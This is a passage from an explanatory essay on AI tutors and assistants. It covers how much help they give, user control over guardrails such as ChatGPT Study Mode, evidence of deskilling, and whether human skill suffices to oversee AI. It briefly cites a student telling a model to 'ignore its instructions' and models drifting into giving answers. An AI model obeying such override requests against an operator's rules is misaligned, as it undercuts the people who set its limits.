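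Within each of these groups, the program picked every task for some students and let the rest choose from three. Students who could choose put more effort into understanding the material, but they did not score significantly higher on the test. The three tasks had the same difficulty and support and differed only in details, such as the age and habits of the person in the problem, so the experiment provides little evidence about letting users decide how much help to get.

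Giving users a small choice may not help if the options are too alike. In *Combining shared control with variability over surface features* (Corbalan, Kester and Van Merriënboer, 2009), 94 students solved problems about inherited traits. Students who could choose among tasks that differed from the last one, such as a problem about a plant after one about an animal, scored 7.0 out of 12 on a later test, while those who could choose only among similar tasks scored 5.3. But neither group clearly differed from students who had no choice.

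Other systems give the user a more important decision. In *Exploring shared control in upper primary school learners*, 98 fifth graders chose whether their next mathematics problems should be easy, medium or hard, and the program then picked the problems. The children fell into four groups according to how they used this control, so the same choice led to different kinds of practice.

Corbalan, van Merriënboer and Kicken write in *Shared Control Over Task Selection* that people need practice to become good at directing their own learning, but already need that skill to use their freedom well. Shared control might help resolve this paradox, because a shortlist lets people practise choosing while the system rules out the worst options. For the analyst, a useful shortlist might contain a hint about one-off charges, a worked example from another company and ten more minutes to work alone. This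 would give her a say in the form and timing of help, which the students in Corbalan's study did not have.

### When the system misjudges the user

All of these systems can misjudge what the user knows. An assistant that treats an experienced analyst as a beginner may hinder her with explanations she doesn't need, a problem known as the expertise reversal effect. It may also leave a beginner stuck by treating her as an expert.

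Language models are not necessarily good at this kind of judgment. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a widely used language model with a much smaller program designed to track what students know. Both predicted whether students would answer their next question correctly. Given one question that a student got right and one that a student got wrong, the specialised program predicted a higher chance of success for the first 83 percent of the time.

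The language model did worse, even after extra training on the task. It made more errors early in a sequence of questions, when the system has the least information about a student and a bad decision about help can do the most harm. Its estimates of a student's knowledge sometimes moved in the wrong direction. A newer model might do better, but one or two answers give any model little evidence of what a student knows.

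Information about a student also helps little if the tutor doesn't act on it. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (2025), Borchers and Shou removed one piece of information at a time, such as the student's mistakes or the skills the problem required, from 75 real tutoring situations. The replies of three older language models barely changed, except in some cases when the student's mistakes were left out.

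Taking the decision away from users helps only if the system's errors are smaller than theirs. In the earlier made-up example of a full explanation, users who overestimated their knowledge by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 would gain an average of 2.13 points. A system that misjudged everyone's knowledge by 0.3, too high for half of the users and too low for the rest, would produce the same average gain, because its opposite errors harm different people and do not cancel out. If it were wrong by only 0.15, the average gain would rise to 2.53.

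A system that adjusts help after each attempt can recover from a mistake more easily than one that sets each user's level of help once. If CoMeT reduces help too soon and the learner gets stuck again, it raises the level again within a few messages. This depends on the learner showing that something is wrong, and people who mistakenly think they understand may not do so.

Designers can also avoid estimating skill. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026) describes a workplace learning tool that limits what people can request once they start an independent attempt at a new problem. The limit begins at the same point for everyone. Some people will lose help too soon and others will keep it too long, but everyone knows when the limit will begin. Tests checked that the tool passed the right instructions to the AI model but did not measure whether people learned more.

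### What the system has to observe

A system has to collect information about the user to adjust its help. Chung's platform, for example, kept a timed record of every message and code edit. More detailed records may improve the system's estimates, but users may not want to share them.

In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 330 secondary school students in China about AI tutors for mathematics. If a tutor could detect that they were stuck, 52.4 percent wanted it to start with small hints and gradually give more help. Another 24.2 percent wanted help only when they asked for it, and 20.3 percent welcomed reminders or help they hadn't asked for.

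| Information | Students willing to let the tutor use it |
|---|---|
| The steps they take to solve a problem | 74.5% |
| The mistakes they often make | 73.0% |
| How long they have been stuck | 55.2% |
| Whether they are paying attention | 34.8% |
| None of these | 8.5% |

Most students therefore accepted the kind of information CoMeT uses, which comes from their messages and work. Far fewer accepted monitoring of their attention, and only 23.0 percent wanted a tutor to intervene when they were distracted. But about a quarter would not share even their steps, so a system that adjusts help would have little information about them.

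The students were describing a tutor they had not used, so their behaviour might differ from their answers. Only 3.0 percent wanted a tutor to give them the correct answer when they were stuck, but students in the Turkish experiment often asked the plain chatbot for the answer. The surveyed students might also change their views on privacy once they had seen what a tutor did with the information.

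A record of all the analyst's questions and mistakes would help an assistant adjust its support, but her manager could also use it to judge her performance. If she expects that, she might hide her difficulties or take her questions to another chatbot, and the assistant would overestimate what she can do. Her employer could reduce this risk by keeping the record out of performance reviews and limiting it to her current work.

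## Defaults, off switches and respect for the user's choice

Even an exact measure of the analyst's understanding would not show whether she wants to learn the method. She may hope to run the finance department, or she may be moving to marketing in the spring and need one correct report before she goes. Letting her control how much help the assistant withholds avoids the need to guess. But she may choose late at night, with the report due in the morning, and later regret her choice.

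### The case for letting users decide

Adults give up skills all the time. Many people who own a calculator have forgotten long division, and few managers who pay an accountant regret being unable to do their own taxes. If the analyst spends an hour on price and volume, she has less time to learn to present her results. The Turkish trial shows that students with an unrestricted chatbot can learn less mathematics, but no experiment can show which skills adults should keep. That depends on what they want from their work, which they know better than a software company does.

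The assistant has little information about her purpose. "Why did the margin fall?" could come from a trainee who will face the question every quarter or from a director who needs one number for a meeting. Companies struggle to establish even simpler facts about their users. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT estimates whether someone is under 18 and moves minors to a special version. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a research group at the nonprofit Common Sense Media, describes a test of this feature in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026). In the test, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. If a system can miss an age that users have given it, it is unlikely to work out career plans they haven't mentioned.

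Choice may also affect how hard people work. Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, treats autonomy as a basic psychological need and predicts more lasting motivation when people feel they chose an activity. The experiments on help support only part of this. Learners with more choice put in more effort in Corbalan's study and felt more in control in Otmani's, but they didn't clearly learn more in either study.

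People can also get around restrictions, as some of Eastwood's programming students did by turning to another chatbot. In *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens* (Weldon, 2026), Laura Yeager, an elementary school principal in Oklahoma, predicts that teenagers who want shortcuts will still find them. A student who switches to another chatbot loses the restricted one's hints as well as its guardrail, and the teacher can no longer see what kind of help the student is getting.

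Some control can make people more willing to use good advice. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), where participants forecast students' test scores and could choose to rely on a statistical model they knew was imperfect. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points. Those who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate as a result. In another experiment, about as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by two points as when they could adjust them by ten.

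People therefore seem to want some say over the result, and a little may be enough. An assistant that withholds finished analyses might keep more of its users if they could set, for example, how many hints it gives before explaining the method. But Dietvorst and his co-authors did not test such an assistant. Their participants chose whether to use a forecast, and the experiments did not measure whether anyone became better at forecasting.

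### Choices people would take back

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to have that want. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish she didn't. Similarly, a user may ask for a finished answer and wish she didn't want one, as many of the chess students with a help button seem to have done. Present bias, tiredness or a deadline can produce such requests.

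Suppose the analyst decides in January to learn margin analysis, then asks for the finished version in March. An assistant that complies respects her latest decision but undermines the earlier one. Her calm in January isn't enough reason to treat that decision as the real one, since she may have known less then about how busy she would be. A deadline is often a good reason to hand over work, so pressure alone doesn't show that she would regret the choice.

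The reply to the autonomy argument is a good reason to ask people in advance what they want to practise and to help them keep to it. It gives a company much less reason to restrict an adult who never said she wanted to learn. The case for restriction is stronger for children and for professionals whose mistakes harm other people, such as a radiologist who puts her patients at risk by letting her skill decline.

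### A button that turns off the guardrail

Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, observed what students do when they can remove a guardrail. The students were taking an introductory programming course at a large university in Australasia in late 2024. In one weekly lab, they had to write a short function and fix errors in two others. An AI teaching assistant explained concepts but did not write code. After starting a conversation, students could also press a "See Solution" button to generate a full answer.

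Half of the 885 students pressed it for at least one task.

| Tasks on which the student used the button | Share of students | Average exam mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73 |
| One | 18% | 72 |
| Two | 18% | 73 |
| All three | 14% | 66 |

The exam mark is each student's average on three supervised pen-and-paper exams. Students in the bottom quarter were twice as likely as those in the top quarter to reveal all three solutions, and students in the top quarter were the most likely not to use the button.

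Three small tasks could hardly have lowered anyone's exam average by seven points, so the gap mainly reflects which students relied on the button most. Students who used it once or twice got about the same marks as those who never used it. Every student had the button, so the study can't show whether it helped or harmed learning.

Kapoor and colleagues also asked the students to explain their choice. The most common reasons for using the button were being stuck and wanting to check their work. Others were short of time, or curious whether the model would get the answer right. Some admitted to laziness, and one wrote, "don't give us the option to be lazy." Most students who had not used it said they would learn more by solving the problems themselves. Others had found the hints sufficient, and some felt that pressing the button would be cheating, although the course allowed it.

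The effect of deadlines is less clear than these answers suggest. Students in the bottom quarter made 52 percent of their submissions on the last day, compared with 11 percent for the top quarter. But the share of students who used the button was about half for every starting day except the first, when it was 35 percent. The starting date is a crude measure of pressure, though, because a student who starts early may have another assignment due that evening.

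Several features of the lab probably increased use of the button. Instructors had told students they were welcome to use it, and the AI exercise counted for only 0.1 percent of the course grade. The instructions for the first task were to ask the assistant to write the function, which it would refuse to do. The button sent the problem description to the model, but the restricted assistant did not receive it. Some students may therefore have pressed the button because the hints were poor, and better hints might have kept them working.

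Removing the button would have helped the student who asked for this, but it would have taken something useful from students who solved a problem first and then compared solutions. Kapoor and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the assistant shows the solution after a student has been stuck for a long time.

### ChatGPT's Study Mode

The largest AI companies offer a similar choice between tutoring and ordinary answers. In July 2025, OpenAI added Study Mode to ChatGPT, a setting in which the chatbot asks guiding questions, gives hints and checks understanding. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) lists switching it on and off during a conversation as a main feature. Parents could not lock it on, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating*. A student who wanted only the answer had little reason to turn it on.

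*New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's randomized trial of Study Mode with more than 300 college students. Before exams in microeconomics and neuroscience, two groups studied with different versions of Study Mode for about 40 minutes. A control group used online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, without AI summaries. In microeconomics, students with Study Mode scored about 15 percent higher than the control group, equivalent to scoring 69 points rather than 60. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had shortened some students' study time.

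OpenAI compared all the students who were offered Study Mode, including those who hardly used it, with students who were not offered it. This is a sensible way to evaluate an optional tool, because real users may ignore it too. But no group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the result doesn't show whether the guiding questions helped or whether any AI would have done as well. At Middlebury, students who could use AI however they liked also outscored those without it. OpenAI described its results as early, and the trial measured exam scores but didn't follow the students over time.

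In 2026, OpenAI removed Study Mode from the regular ChatGPT menu. *Another death in the AI-in-education family*, a critical blog post, reports that James Donovan, who leads OpenAI's research on learning, confirmed this during a debate. He said ChatGPT would instead detect when students were trying to study and withhold answers, which moved the decision from the user to the system. OpenAI's press office told the blogger that people could still open Study Mode by typing a slash. The blogger found that this worked on the web but not in the mobile app.

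Study Mode has since become easier to find. By October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, it was available on every plan. Users could turn it on by searching the menu or typing "@study", and turn it off by deleting that label.

In August 2026, OpenAI also introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which lets a teenager or a parent with a linked account schedule Study Hours, when new chats start in Study Mode. At other times, the teen version starts with ordinary answers, as Engadget's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* reported, but it may suggest Study Mode if a user seems to be trying to avoid homework.

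A teenager can leave Study Mode even during the Study Hours a parent has set. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that students could do this by deleting the "@study" label, and that a "Show me the answer" option let them skip the tutoring. Study Hours also don't affect conversations already open. Parents therefore can't rely on the feature to block answers, but it may still help a teenager who wants to study and needs a reminder.

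Administrators of certain university ChatGPT Edu accounts can require Study Mode, which removes the control for turning it off. The requirement does not cover Projects or GPTs, which are customised versions of the chatbot. OpenAI also warns that Study Mode sometimes gives direct answers. Annie, an 11th grader whom Weldon interviewed, noticed that ChatGPT could stop teaching her the way she had asked as a conversation got longer.

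### Learning modes at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic introduced a learning mode for its assistant Claude in April 2025, at first only for education accounts. Later that year, it added the mode to a menu of styles that anyone could use, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. Anthropic is now removing that menu. Users who want the mode have to find the "Learning" skill in a directory, install it and activate it in a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*.

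Northeastern University's *System Instructions for a Claude Learning Mode Project* (2025) gives sample instructions for a calculus course. Under these instructions, Claude should tutor students who want to understand a concept or work through a problem, but help directly if they explicitly ask for study materials or a summary. If the purpose is unclear, Claude should briefly ask.

In the Learning style of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude writes the routine code and leaves a few lines for the user wherever the program needs a design decision, such as how to handle errors. It explains what to consider, then waits. Like CoMeT, it leaves some decisions to the learner, but the learner also has to write the code for them. Anthropic's *Output styles* notes that a style is an instruction that is not enforced, and that no style is on by default.

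Google introduced its version, Guided Learning, in August 2025. Google's *Guided Learning in Gemini* describes it as a companion that asks open-ended questions and breaks problems into steps. Users of the ordinary Gemini app have to select it. In schools, Google has changed the defaults twice within a few months. Torney reports in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that Google switched on Gemini for many students in August 2026 without asking their schools first. He found that students could easily leave Guided Learning, after which Gemini would write whole essays for them.

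In November, Google announced that it would make Guided Learning the default chatbot in Google Classroom, its software for schools. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google will switch off Gemini for school students unless schools opt in* that Gemini and Google Search would stay off for school students until their schools turned them on. Meltzer (2026) warned in *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes* that districts trying to ban AI entirely could face a difficult tradeoff. The opt-in requirement gives schools more control over whether students have the AI. Its effect on learning will depend partly on how easily students can still leave Guided Learning.

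| Product in late 2026 | Does it start by tutoring? | Who controls this? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for adults | No | The user, in each chat |
| ChatGPT for Teens | During Study Hours | A teenager or parent sets the hours, and the teenager can leave in any chat |
| Some ChatGPT Edu accounts | If the university requires it | An administrator |
| Claude | No | The user, by installing a skill |
| Claude Code | No | The user, by choosing a style |
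| Gemini app | No | The user, by selecting Guided Learning |
| Google Classroom | Yes, under the November changes | Google sets the default, and schools decide whether to turn Gemini on |

Adults who do nothing therefore get ordinary answers from all three companies. Defaults can matter even when people are free to change them, as Crooks and colleagues found with optional lesson material.

### When the user wants only the answer

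Anthropic and OpenAI also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026), Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and should encourage independent thinking. It should not encourage reliance that is against a person's real interests, and the test is whether the person would endorse that reliance after reflecting on it. In Anthropic's example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills.

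OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on who gave which instruction. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI says it aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as safety allows. In an example from the first edition, published in 2024, the operator of an algebra website has told the model never to give away answers. When a frustrated student tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the model should keep guiding the student, because the operator's instruction outranks the student's.

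Both documents settle the simplest cases. The director who needs one number for a meeting should get it. A student on a tutoring website should get hints, because the operator has decided what the tool is for. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere.

The analyst who asked for lessons in January but wants the finished report in March is a harder case. The constitution rightly focuses on what she would want on reflection, but Claude can't observe that. Her January request is evidence that she wants to learn, though her deadline suggests she has good reason to postpone the lesson. Under the Model Spec, a user's later instruction normally replaces an earlier one, so she would get the report. That rule is clear, but she would also get the report if she were acting on an impulse she had asked for help resisting.

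An assistant can often avoid the conflict by giving her the report and offering to go through the method the next morning. It could also ask one short question, as in Northeastern's sample instructions. If she makes the same request every night and never returns for the lesson, neither would help much, and she would need a limit she had agreed to earlier.

### Four ways to set a limit

A designer can leave the choice entirely to the user, start with a guardrail that the user can turn off, let the user set a limit in advance, or let a school or employer set the limit. To compare how these options might turn out, using invented numbers, suppose the analyst asks for 100 finished analyses over a year. In 40 cases, she would on reflection prefer to do the work herself, and each answer she receives deprives her of practice worth 4 units. In the other 60, she needs only the result, and each refusal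 wastes 3 units of her time.

| Design | Practice missed (cases) | Needed answers refused (cases) | Total loss (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice, and she always asks | 40 | 0 | 160 |
| Default guardrail, which she turns off more often when she needs only the result | 24 | 6 | 114 |
| Default guardrail, which she always turns off | 40 | 0 | 160 |
| Her own advance limit, wrong in one case out of five | 8 | 12 | 68 |
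| Employer's limit on training tasks, wrong in three cases out of ten | 12 | 18 | 102 |
| Employer's limit on everything | 0 | 60 | 180 |

The ranking depends on the invented numbers. If her employer classified her tasks as accurately as she did, its limit would produce the same loss as hers. The loss in this example depends on how well a limit separates practice from work where only the result counts.

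The value of a blanket limit also depends on the mix of tasks. With these losses, it does better than free choice only if more than about 43 percent of the requests concern work she would want to practise. Nearly every exercise in a mathematics class is practice, which helps explain why a restriction can make sense there but be a nuisance in an office.

An off switch reduces the harm from a badly chosen default, but it protects learning only if people use it selectively. If the analyst turns off the guardrail every time, she has to click once more and gets no more practice than she would without it. Kapoor's study recorded how often students removed a guardrail, but couldn't show how often they were right to do so. Researchers could find out by asking students before a task whether they wanted to learn from it, recording what they did, and testing them later without AI.

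A limit that users set in advance fits the autonomy argument best, because it carries out their own decision. ChatGPT's Study Hours work this way when a teenager chooses the schedule, but they are so easy to exit that the limit may fail when the teenager needs it. A stronger version might let users change the schedule at any time but delay the change until the next day, though it would need an exception for emergencies. People were able to make such choices with the idle timer in the Rush Hour puzzles, but its effect on their skill is unknown. Advance limits also don't help people who never set one.

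The strongest evidence supports limits set by schools and employers, since the tutor in the Turkish trial avoided the harm that the plain chatbot caused. Schools and employers often know which tasks are meant as training, and an employer has a legitimate interest in limiting AI help if it will later depend on the analyst to work without it. But an employer may also care more about this week's reports than about her long-term skill, or keep a restriction long after she has learned the method. She should be able to see the rule, know when it will end and ask for an exception.

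No experiment has compared all four designs. For now, the analyst and her manager could reasonably agree on a few tasks that she will do without finished answers during her first months, leaving her free to use the assistant as she likes for everything else. A company that sells the assistant can't make that agreement for them, but it can provide the setting and make sure it works.

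## Whether practised skill is enough to oversee capable AI

The analyst and her manager might agree that she will do some tasks without finished answers from the assistant. If so, they are assuming that the skill she gains will help her check the assistant's work later, when it does most of the work. This assumption is part of a longer argument that letting users control AI help puts oversight at risk. Users who control the help often ask for answers, so they get less practice, develop less skill and catch fewer of the AI's errors.

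The evidence for the first part of this argument is fairly good for people learning something new and mixed for experienced professionals. There is much less evidence for the second part, which also gets harder to defend once the AI is better at the task than the person checking it.

### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without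 AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. The article reports this as a 17 percent difference, although 4.15 is about 15 percent of 27. Because the sample was small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI group was not clearly faster, though everyone in it finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not.

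The quiz tested whether people understood the ideas behind the library, could read code and say what it did, and could find and diagnose errors. The gap between the groups was largest for finding errors and smallest for reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but they offer a plausible explanation. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical AI user ran into one. Fixing some of these errors taught programmers ideas that the quiz covered, such as when a program has to wait for an operation to finish.

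Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
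| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions and ended by handing over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who kept asking it to fix their code may have scored lowest because they were struggling from the start. Still, the pattern matches the fraction experiments, in which people who asked for hints did better later than those who asked for answers. Effort alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because people who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

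The experiment took about an hour, and the programmers didn't need to know Trio afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with today's coding agents, which write whole programs with little human input, but they did not test one. Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports differences in practice habits between cohorts of learners that are consistent with AI use, but the field data can't show that AI caused them.

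### Professionals who already have the skill

Unlike these programmers, an experienced analyst has a skill to lose. The best-known evidence about such people comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, they used it for some colonoscopies and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of them before and 22.4 percent after, a fall of 6 percentage points,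 with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

This was an observational study, and the AI was not the only thing that changed between its two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The study covered 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Busier doctors might have looked less carefully even without the introduction of AI.

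The results with the AI switched on also raise doubts. In the second period, doctors with AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, no more than they had found alone a few months earlier. Yet such systems raised detection by about eight percentage points in randomized trials. Perhaps the doctors' own detection had fallen too far for the AI to make up for it, or a change in patients or workload had lowered detection both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy stayed almost the same.

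A later trial in Norway found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
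|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

This result is reassuring, but it is uncertain enough to allow for a fall of about five percentage points in either group, almost as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors also had about 17 months more experience by the last phase, which could have hidden some decline.

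Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If the effect disappears once the AI is gone, the Polish doctors may have got used to looking less carefully but still been able to recognise an adenoma. A habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill, though a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way. Few other clinical studies address the question. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one.

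Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, although only two ever practised with all the automatic aids off. They had more trouble with tasks that required thought, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. When navigating without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet.

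Casner and colleagues did not test these pilots before they began using automation, so the study can't show how much skill the pilots lost. But the pattern fits a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, in which newly trained pilots stopped flying for four months. Afterwards, they could still handle the controls well but were much worse at recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations.

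These findings are worrying for oversight because an overseer has to notice when something has failed. They also suggest a partial remedy. The pilots' performance on the thinking tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying, so people who follow the machine's work closely may keep more of their skill. Airlines already expect crews to check some of the flight computer's calculations with rough ones of their own.

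### When it makes sense to let a skill go

People can lose a skill even if they are patient and judge themselves accurately. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model that combines a worker's effort, *e*, skill, *s*, and AI help, *a*. In the simplest version, total input is their sum, *x* = *e* + *s* + *a*. More input raises output, with diminishing returns, and the worker prefers less effort, other things being equal.

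The worker therefore adds effort until another unit is no longer worthwhile. If she stops when skill, AI help and effort add up to *x*\*, her best effort is *e* = *x*\* − *s* − *a*, or zero if skill and AI help already reach *x*\*. Until effort reaches zero, each extra unit of AI help reduces it by one unit. This reduction is reasonable, since she gets the same output with less work.

But in the model, more effort also makes workers more likely to move up a skill level, while forgetting moves them down at a constant rate. Aouad and colleagues prove that more AI help never raises a group of workers' long-run skill level, and lowers it whenever the help replaces effort that would have built skill.

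Output may also fall, depending on the numbers. In this invented example, each unit of input adds one unit of output up to 10, and half a unit beyond that. Effort costs 0.8 per unit, so it is worthwhile only until total input reaches 10. Skilled workers have a skill of 8 and unskilled workers have none. Each month, a skilled worker has a 10 percent chance of losing the skill. An unskilled worker has a 1 percent chance of gaining it, plus 4 percentage points for every unit of effort.

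| AI help | Effort by an unskilled worker | Workers who are skilled in the long run | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 71% | 10.7 |
| 8 | 2 | 47% | 11.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 9% | 10.4 |
| 14 | 0 | 9% | 12.4 |

When AI help rises from 8 to 10, unskilled workers stop making any effort, few people become skilled and average output falls. When it reaches 14, average output is at its highest level, although hardly anyone is skilled. A company that looked only at output would be satisfied with this result, even if nobody was left who could tell when the AI was wrong.

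In the main result, output falls along the way only if people forget quickly and the AI reduces their skill by more than it directly raises output. Aouad and colleagues think this is more likely for new and advanced skills, such as using an unfamiliar library, than for basic ones.

The workers in the main model think only about the present, but Aouad and colleagues report that output can also fall when workers plan ahead. If the analyst plans ahead, she will keep a skill only when it is worth the effort to her. If an error she missed would mostly harm customers or patients, she could sensibly let the skill go even though they would want her to keep it.

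A second version of the model, in which the AI sometimes fails, is closer to the problem of oversight. Workers decide how much effort to put in before they know whether the AI will produce anything useful. If the AI becomes more helpful when it works but fails just as often, workers put in less effort, so there is less human work to fall back on when it fails. For some kinds of task, this makes average output worse.

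The model is theoretical and represents AI help as a replacement for effort. Seven of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study asked the assistant only about concepts and fixed their own errors. More help doesn't necessarily reduce practice for people who use AI this way.

### Doing a task and checking it

Even if the analyst has lost some skill, she won't necessarily catch fewer errors, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 × 97 is correct. Similarly, the analyst can see that a gain of $100 and a loss of $110 add up to a fall of $10, even if she has forgotten how to separate volume from price.

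Other errors don't make the analysis inconsistent. If the assistant treats a one-off charge as a running cost, its sums may all still be right. To notice the mistake, she has to know that such charges exist, that this one looks unusual and that it would change the conclusion. People often learn this by doing analyses and getting them wrong, which may be why the largest gap Shen and Tamkin found was in spotting errors.

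Skill also doesn't help if people don't use it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers who supervise coding agents tend to trust an agent's plan to show what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They could read the code, but don't, to save time. Similarly, the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment misjudged more than half of the images for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. Practice without AI would do little for overseers whose main problem is that they trust the AI too much or are short of time.

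To test the second part of the argument directly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to several weeks of work with unrestricted AI, restricted AI or no AI. Everyone would then review the same AI-written work, which would contain a few errors, without knowing how many. The researchers would count the errors people caught and the correct work they rejected.

Experiments like this are hard to find. Shen and Tamkin's comes closest, but their programmers knew they were looking for errors and took the quiz straight after the tasks. The colonoscopy studies measured how many growths doctors found without AI, not whether they noticed the AI's mistakes. Casner's team tested whether pilots noticed unannounced failures, but had no comparison group of pilots who had used less automation. It is reasonable to expect that people who have practised less will miss more errors, especially those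 that leave no inconsistency, but nobody knows how many more.

### How many errors get through

How much a loss of skill matters also depends on how often the AI is wrong. The number of errors that get through is the number of outputs, times the share that are wrong, times the share of errors the overseer misses. Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 analyses and 5 percent of them are wrong. An analyst who catches 60 percent of the 50 errors lets 20 through. If her skill declines and she catches only 40 percent, she lets 30 through.

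If a better assistant is wrong only 1 percent of the time, it makes 10 errors, and she misses 6 of them if she catches 40 percent. Even if she catches none, 10 get through, half as many as when she was at her best with the weaker assistant. If only the number of errors matters, better AI can therefore more than make up for lost skill.

The share of errors she catches might well fall as the AI improves. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people created diagrams with an AI that was wrong 10, 30 or 50 percent of the time, and those who saw more errors used the AI less. The experiment measured how much people used the AI, not whether they checked its work, but someone who hardly ever sees an error probably has less reason to look for one.

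Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. Suppose 2 of the weaker assistant's 50 errors are severe and the other 48 are routine. Missing a severe error causes a loss of 100 units, and missing a routine one causes a loss of 1. The better assistant makes the same 2 severe errors but only 8 routine ones. If the analyst is equally likely to catch either kind, the average losses are as follows.

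| AI errors in 1,000 outputs | Share she catches | Errors that get through | Average loss (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 20 | 99 |
| 50 | 40% | 30 | 149 |
| 10 | 40% | 6 | 125 |
| 10 | 0% | 10 | 208 |

With the better assistant and a less skilled analyst, fewer than a third as many errors get through as in the first row, but the loss is greater. If severe errors had also become five times rarer, as routine ones roughly did, the loss would have been only about 30 units. The outcome depends on whether better AI removes severe errors as fast as routine ones, which a falling average error rate does not show.

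*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* describes how Air France flight 447 stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, after its automatic systems detected faulty airspeed readings and handed control to the crew. One contributing cause, according to the accident report, was that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. Airline industry guidance now recommends that pilots practise manual flying regularly. Such practice makes sense where failures are rare and severe and people have only moments to act. It is less necessary in an office that can take another day over a report.

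### When the AI is better than the person checking it

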